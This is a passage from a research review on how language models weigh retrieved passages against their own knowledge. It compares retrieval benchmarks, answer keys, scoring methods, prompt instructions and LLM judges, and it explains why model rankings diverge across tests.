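A careful human reader would look at who published a page and when. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) isolates the effect of the publisher on language models by pairing conflicting facts that are equally plausible and varying only the source, such as a newspaper, a government body or social media. If the facts were not equally plausible, a model might prefer the newspaper's version only because it sounded more likely.

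The clearest figures on how much a source's name affects a model's judgment come from a slightly different task. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) had vision-language models rate the credibility of news articles that were either well sourced or full of warning signs, each shown under the name of a more or less credible outlet. On the paper's scale, the outlet's name changed the rating more than the article's content did (5.79 versus 3.29). When the prompt told the model to ignore the outlet and weigh only the evidence, the effect of the name fell to 0.65 and that of the content rose to 8.02.

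So these models can judge an article on its content, but don't by default. Ignoring the outlet isn't always better, since a publisher's record is useful evidence when the reader can't check the facts. The ratings also don't show which outlet's answer a model would repeat in a RAG system.

Models in DRUID may use fact-checking sites more mainly because the sites' articles usually discuss the exact claim, rather than because of the sites' credibility. References to outside sources within the text made little difference, as a 2024 study by Wan and colleagues also found with artificial text.

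The evidence on dates is weaker still. Llama and Pythia relied more on pages published after the claim, but later pages are more likely to discuss the claim itself, and some are fact-checks of it. The correlation therefore doesn't show that either model used the date. This is a serious gap because, for facts that change, the date is often the only way to tell a correction from an error.

### Judging by agreement and plausibility

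Agreement among pages is useful only if the pages are independent. Five sites that copy the same press release provide only one piece of evidence. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tests whether models take this into account, using fictional scenarios that vary how reliable the sources are and how independent the evidence is. According to the paper, a model's sensitivity to these cues does not measure whether its answers are true.

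ClashEval provides indirect evidence about agreement by retesting two models with four related documents added to the original one. When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o's rate of adopting the false answer fell from 58.2% to 38.3%. When only the passage was right, its use of the passage fell much less, from 90.3% to 86.8%, so it became better at distinguishing correct passages from false ones. Claude Opus did not, since its adoption of false answers fell only from 28.7% to 23.7%, while its use of correct passages fell from 90.1% to 77.8%. The extra documents may have contradicted the false passage or just drawn attention away from it.

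Plausibility has the best support of the four cues. It explains why models in ClashEval resisted extreme values, and why GPT-4o rejected "Simpsonsopolis" as a footballer's birthplace but accepted Sevastopol in place of Simferopol. It also fits the results of Chen, Qian and colleagues. The five-step check raised Gemini's accuracy from 58.4% to 88.0% on swapped names and from 56.0% to 83.2% on logical contradictions, but made no clear difference on altered dates. A wrong year may not conflict with anything else the model has learned, as a wrong name often does.

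The cue fails when a false claim is believable. Chen, Qian and colleagues gave Gemini 500 questions about common misconceptions, each with a passage asserting the misconception, and it answered 15.0% correctly. The five steps raised this to 62.0%. The researchers didn't test Gemini on these questions without the passages, so it may have gotten some of them wrong anyway.

Models more easily ignore a page that lacks the answer than one that gives a false answer, because only the false page offers an alternative to what is in memory. Do and colleagues found that when the search missed the right pages, models that could answer from memory usually did so.

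Plausibility also depends on what a model already knows. GPT-4o answered only 8.8% of ClashEval's news questions closed-book, so it had little basis for rejecting a false score or casualty figure unless the number was absurd. People most need retrieval for questions like these, and a model has to judge the passage by its source, its date and the other retrieved pages.

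## Why the benchmarks reach different verdicts

Suppose a model has learned that Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, but the only passage in the prompt credits Joseph Lister. The table shows how four benchmarks' counterfactual tests would score four possible responses.

| Response | RGB | RAG-Bench | FaithEval | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Joseph Lister" | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
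| "Alexander Fleming" | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| "I can't tell from the passage" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| "A passage says Joseph Lister, but it was Alexander Fleming" | Correct | Wrong | Correct | No category |

The item has to be adapted to fit the benchmarks. RGB would supply five documents, all edited to name Lister. RAG-Bench always includes a gold passage, so its column applies to a prompt that also contains the Fleming passage. FaithEval's prompt would list four options and include an instruction to use only the context. ClashEval scores this item only because the model's closed-book answer was right. It classifies each response as matching the passage's answer, the closed-book answer or neither, so a response that gives both answers has no obvious category.

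The RGB column shows only accuracy. Chen and colleagues also check whether the model points out the error, and an answer of only "Alexander Fleming" fails that check. The response with both names would probably pass their model-based check, but it would fail the phrase match because it lacks the fixed warning.

### One set of responses, two rankings

If each response names only one answer, then

share giving the passage's answer + share giving the true answer + share giving anything else = 100%

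When the retrieved passage gives a false answer, a response can't both repeat that answer and be correct, so a model that repeats it 80% of the time can give the true answer at most 20% of the time.

Take two invented models that each answer 100 questions with a false passage in the prompt.

| | Passage's answer | True answer | Something else | Score if the passage is the key | Score if the truth is the key |
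|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 80% | 12% |
| Model B | 30 | 62 | 8 | 30% | 62% |

Model A wins by 50 points under FaithEval's rule and loses by 50 under RGB's, although neither model's responses have changed.

The ranking of real models can also reverse depending on whether a benchmark rewards following the passage or giving the true answer. In ClashEval, on questions where the model's memory was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-3.5 gave the passage's answer twice as often as Claude Opus and the true answer less than half as often.

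The ranking doesn't always reverse, because models differ in how often they give a third answer, one that matches neither the passage nor the truth. In ClashEval, Llama 3 scored below GPT-3.5 under both keys. Third answers were even more common among the small models that Setiawan tested. Of their 2,350 answers to questions with a misleading passage, 59.6% repeated the passage, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and only 4.3% were true, so most of the answers that didn't repeat the passage were still wrong.

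*When Context Misleads* (2026) tests newer models on a benchmark that counts the true answer as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer 49.57% of the time, the context's answer 40.43% and something else 10.00%. The benchmark leaves out the third group and ranks models by the true answer's share of the rest, much like the memorization ratio. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 49.57 / (49.57 + 40.43), or 55.08%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash came last with 13.56%. If the context's answer counted as correct instead, the ranking would reverse, with Gemini 3.5 Flash first at 86.44% and GPT-5.6 Sol last at 44.92%.

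### Responses that pass both keys

The 100% limit no longer holds when a response can name both answers. "A passage says Joseph Lister, but it was Alexander Fleming" contains both keys, so contains-answer scoring counts it as correct whichever one the benchmark uses. A model that always answered like this would score 100% on both. In general,

score with the passage as key + score with the truth as key = 100% + share naming both − share naming neither

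If the two scores add up to more than 100%, some responses must have named both answers.

Strict exact match would give the same response zero under either key. F1 would give it 0.36, because two of its nine words (not counting the article) match the key. This is probably the most useful of the four responses, but its score depends almost entirely on the scoring method.

The scoring method can also change a ranking when the answer key stays the same. In RAG-Bench, the untrained LLaMA2-7B scores higher than Qwen-7B on average strict exact match (43.2 vs. 42.6) but lower on F1 (56.7 vs. 58.2). In RGB, ChatGPT and Qwen similarly swap places on how often they abstain when a model judge replaces phrase matching. Jeripity Venkata used substring matching that counted only words of at least six letters, so a response of "Nolan" might not register as the director Christopher Nolan.

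### The same conflict in five tasks

*Task Matters* (Sun et al., Findings of ACL 2026) is the most direct test of how much the answer key matters. It puts the same conflict into five tasks that call for different sources.

One study started with questions that have more than one documented answer. An answer counted as a model's stored answer only if the model accepted it and rejected the other under several wordings. This filter left 7,250 questions for GPT-5.2 but only 177 for OLMo2-7B, a small open model.

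One question asks for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. The model's stored answer is fishing, while a passage says that many residents work in fields such as IT, medicine and trading.

| Task | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | The sentence about IT, medicine and trading |
| Answer only from the passage | IT, medicine and trading |
| Answer only from memory | Fishing |
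| Combine the passage with memory | Both |
| Answer from two opposing passages, as in RAG | Both |

Each conflict had a plausible version, which used the other documented answer, and an implausible version, which GPT-4o wrote. For a question about the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the implausible passage attributed them to an alien dance party.

Conflict between the passage and the model's stored answer made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence. When told to answer from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with its stored answer, 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% if the contradiction was implausible. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that matched its stored answer. Under both instructions, the source it was supposed to ignore still affected its answers.

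The memory task scores a model against the answer it gave before seeing the passage, whether or not that answer is true. The plausible passage gives another documented answer. A model that switches to it may be making a reasonable correction, but the task still counts the switch as an error.

A change that helps on one task can hurt on another. Adding an explanation to the plausible passage raised Mistral 7B's score on the passage-only task from 57.5% to 71.5% but lowered its score on the memory task from 15.3% to 7.6%. Repeating the passage also made models rely on it more. In the task with two opposing passages, the share of errors in which models gave only the contradicting answer rose from 23.1% to 48.1%.

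Sun and colleagues' detailed figures show that Mistral scored 44.8% on the passage-only task when the passage matched its memory and 57.5% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. This conflicts with their general claim that every model did best on matching passages.

### How much the instruction matters

Jeripity Venkata tested the effect of the instruction more simply, with 100 PopQA questions and one false sentence for each. The instruction in one prompt was to answer only from the document, and in the other it was to use the model's own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent.

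| Model | Told to use the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | 70.8 |

The false sentence was the same in both prompts, so a high rate of following a passage can reflect a model's default behaviour more than its abilities. The clearest example is Gemini, which followed the false sentence 96.0% of the time even after giving its own answer first, but mostly stopped when told to use its own knowledge.

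Jeripity Venkata calls the instruction the most powerful variable in the study. That holds for four of the models, but DeepSeek gave the false answer less often after answering first (53.4%) than it did with the instruction. The prompt for using stored knowledge also both named the source to trust and warned about errors, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

Sun and colleagues' results seem to conflict with these. GPT-5.2 did badly on their memory task when the passages contained plausible contradictions, while GPT-5.5 almost always ignored Jeripity Venkata's false sentence when told to. Apart from the change of model, the most likely reason is a difference in the false text. Jeripity Venkata drew wrong answers at random, and some were absurd, while Sun and colleagues' plausible passages gave credible alternatives. GPT-5.2's much better score with implausible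 passages fits this explanation. Sun and colleagues' prompt also allowed a model to choose more than one option, so some of the errors may have been responses that chose both the correct and the false answer.

Firmer wording doesn't always make a model follow an instruction more closely. When Sun and colleagues changed "Answer the question based only on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use", Mistral's average score over all the tasks rose from 46.5% to 49.5%, but OLMo2-7B's fell from 44.5% to 30.8%. ClashEval's published rates come from a fairly neutral prompt to use the retrieved context. With a looser prompt that asked for reasonable judgement, its GPT-4 model followed the passage less often.

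An instruction can also improve one score while lowering another. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Telling them to be faithful to the context reduced misled answers, mainly because the models abstained more. They also answered fewer questions correctly when given the gold passage. A benchmark that reports only how often a passage misleads a model would show this as an improvement.

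Some of the misleading passages in *MisleadQA* are true but apply to something else. For example, a passage might give the correct dose for children when the question is about adults. These passages misled models less than false ones did, but they still often led to wrong answers on questions the models otherwise answered correctly. This happened even when the same models, asked separately, recognized that the passage didn't apply.

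### Three kinds of user

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, make the answer key depend on what the user asks for. Some users want answers only from the passages, some want the passages first and memory as a fallback, and some want memory first and the passages only when the model is unsure. For the penicillin question and a model that is sure about Fleming, the correct answers would be:

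| User's preference | Fleming passage | Lister passage | Sea otter passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages only | Fleming | Lister | "I don't know" |
| Passages first | Fleming | Lister | Fleming |
| Memory first | Fleming | Fleming | Fleming |

The strictest score counts a question as correct only if the model gets all nine cases right. None of the four models tested, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, scored above 50% on any of three question sets, and the smallest Llama model sometimes scored close to zero. A model can score below 50% and still be accurate on most individual cases, because one that got each case right 90% of the time would pass all nine only about 39% of the time (0.9⁹) if its errors were independent.

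When passages from HotpotQA conflicted, telling models to use only the retrieved passages raised the Qwen models' accuracy by nearly 20 points but lowered the Llama models' accuracy by up to 10. Benchmarks that use different instructions could therefore rank the two families differently.

The restriction lowered scores when the passages were correct, by up to 12.1 points for Qwen2.5 7B. In a sample of HotpotQA questions that this model got wrong only under the restriction, 84% of its responses were "I don't know". As in *MisleadQA*, telling a model to rely on its passages also made it less likely to answer when they were correct.

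### Judges with knowledge of their own

The conflict between the supplied text and what a model learned in training also affects a model used as a judge. If the answer key gives the false answer "Joseph Lister", the judge has to mark that answer correct.

Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts on 50 free-text responses with those of two people. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and each person. In their example, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the answer key was "Yes". The response repeated the passage's claim that most tooth pain is treatable at home, along with its advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

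Sun and colleagues saw GPT-4o lean towards its own knowledge when judging the cases they read, so they switched most of their tasks to multiple choice. They suspect that stronger models could be worse judges in this respect, though they didn't test any. The sample of 50 is small, and some of the disagreements may have had other causes.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) shows how a judge can create an apparent conflict effect. Nine open models turned structured facts into text in four languages, and judges rated how faithful the text was. With Kimi K3 as the judge, counterfactual inputs lowered the average rating by 0.049, about 1% of the scale. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judging the same outputs, the drop was 0.177. Human labels showed that the judges were more lenient when the input was factual, and this bias was several times as large as the drop under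 Kimi K3. A researcher who had used only DeepSeek could easily have concluded that models write less faithfully when their input is counterfactual.

### Five choices behind each score

The table compares the tests in this literature on the choices most likely to change a result.

| Test | Counts as correct | Instruction | Gold passage in the prompt | Source of the misleading text | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
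| Longpre and colleagues | Neither source; reports which one the model used | None; trained on the task | No | Program swaps a name | Strict exact match |
| Xie and colleagues | Neither source; reports which one the model used | Use the passages and own knowledge | Sometimes | ChatGPT writes a passage | Multiple choice |
| RGB, false documents | True answer | Warns of errors | No | People edit the answer | Contains-answer, plus a phrase match and judge for warnings |
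| RAG-Bench | True answer | Not given in the paper | Yes | Answer swapped in a gold passage | Strict exact match and F1 |
| Cuconasu and colleagues | Answer in the gold passage | Copy at most five tokens, or abstain | Yes, in the main test | None; random text | Contains-answer |
| Amiraz and colleagues | Abstention | Use only the document | No | Search results and passages by Claude | Probability of abstaining |
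| FaithEval, false science | Passage's answer | Use only the context | No | GPT-4o writes a passage | Contains-answer |
| FaithConflict | Document's claim | Summarize | No | False claim in a template | Model judge |
| ClashEval | Whichever source is right | Use the retrieved context | Only when unaltered | Model or program changes a value | Match to passage, memory or neither |

Three of these benchmarks tested a version of GPT-3.5, and the effect of a gold passage is visible in its scores. The model scored only 9% on RGB's altered documents in English and kept a correct remembered answer 23.7% of the time in ClashEval, but it kept 90% of its accuracy in RAG-Bench, where the prompt also contained the correct passage. How robust the model appears against false text therefore depends largely on whether anything else in the prompt supports the truth.

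Differences in instructions don't fully explain why the benchmarks disagree. FaithEval's prompt tells the model to rely on the context much more strictly than ClashEval's does, yet GPT-4o gave the false answer less often in FaithEval (47.5%) than in ClashEval (60.8%). The stricter instruction seems to have mattered less than two other differences: FaithEval's false answers can be absurd, while ClashEval's are often small changes to numbers, and FaithEval lists the true answer among the options.

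### Studies that use several benchmarks

Running the same models on RGB, RAG-Bench, FaithEval and ClashEval would separate differences between models from differences between tests, but a study that does this is hard to find. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) comes closest in scale, with more than 50 models and over 40 safety and security tests, but it includes only FaithEval of the four benchmarks.

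Their hallucination score can also hide a difference in answer keys. It averages FaithEval with TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, and SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. A model can do well on all three, since the other two supply no passage that contradicts the truth. But a model that answers "Wood is buoyant" in FaithEval loses points for a true statement, and the average doesn't show why.

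*FaithfulRAG* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 7B on four sets of questions involving knowledge conflicts. The model scored between 53.1% and 78.7% with the full context, and between 4.2% and 40.7% without it. Because one model's scores can differ by more than 25 points between tests meant to study the same problem, comparing two models' scores from different datasets is not very informative.

### Values and measurement

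Some disagreements between the benchmarks would remain even if every measurement were perfect. For example, FaithEval rewards a model for repeating a false passage, while RGB rewards it for correcting the error. A clear request from the user can often settle which the model should do.

Evaluations also differ on correct answers that the passages don't support. RGB's abstention test rejects them, while *Astute RAG* accepts them. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each sufficient passage with a slightly edited version that lacks the key information. It treats a correct answer to the edited version as a possible sign that the model is relying on memory.

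Benchmarks also score declining to answer differently, in ways that are defensible for their own tasks. Deniz and colleagues count "I don't know" as free of hallucination in SimpleQA, while FaithConflict counts a refusal to summarize as unfaithful.

The dispute about random passages, by contrast, is about measurement. Mazuryk and colleagues used the same answer key as Cuconasu and colleagues, and with a gold passage in the prompt, most of the benefit of random passages disappeared when the prompt wording and output limit changed. The old disagreement about whether models are stubborn or receptive is also mostly about measurement, since both sides counted which source a model followed without having to decide which it should follow. The same goes for the rankings that change with the scorer or the judge.

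RGB and RAG-Bench both count the true answer as correct when a model is given false text. But RGB tests whether the model can reject false documents without a true passage to help it, while RAG-Bench tests whether it can choose between a true passage and a false one.

Better design can make these distinctions easier to see. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) tests each of 1,000 items with no context, misleading context, correct context and irrelevant context. The question, the true answer and the plausible wrong answer stay the same, so a difference between conditions can't come from using different questions. ClashEval and *When Context Misleads* report how often models gave each source's answer, so readers who would count the other source's answer as correct can re-rank the models. FaithEval's counterfactual scores don't allow this, because they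 group true answers with the other answers marked wrong.
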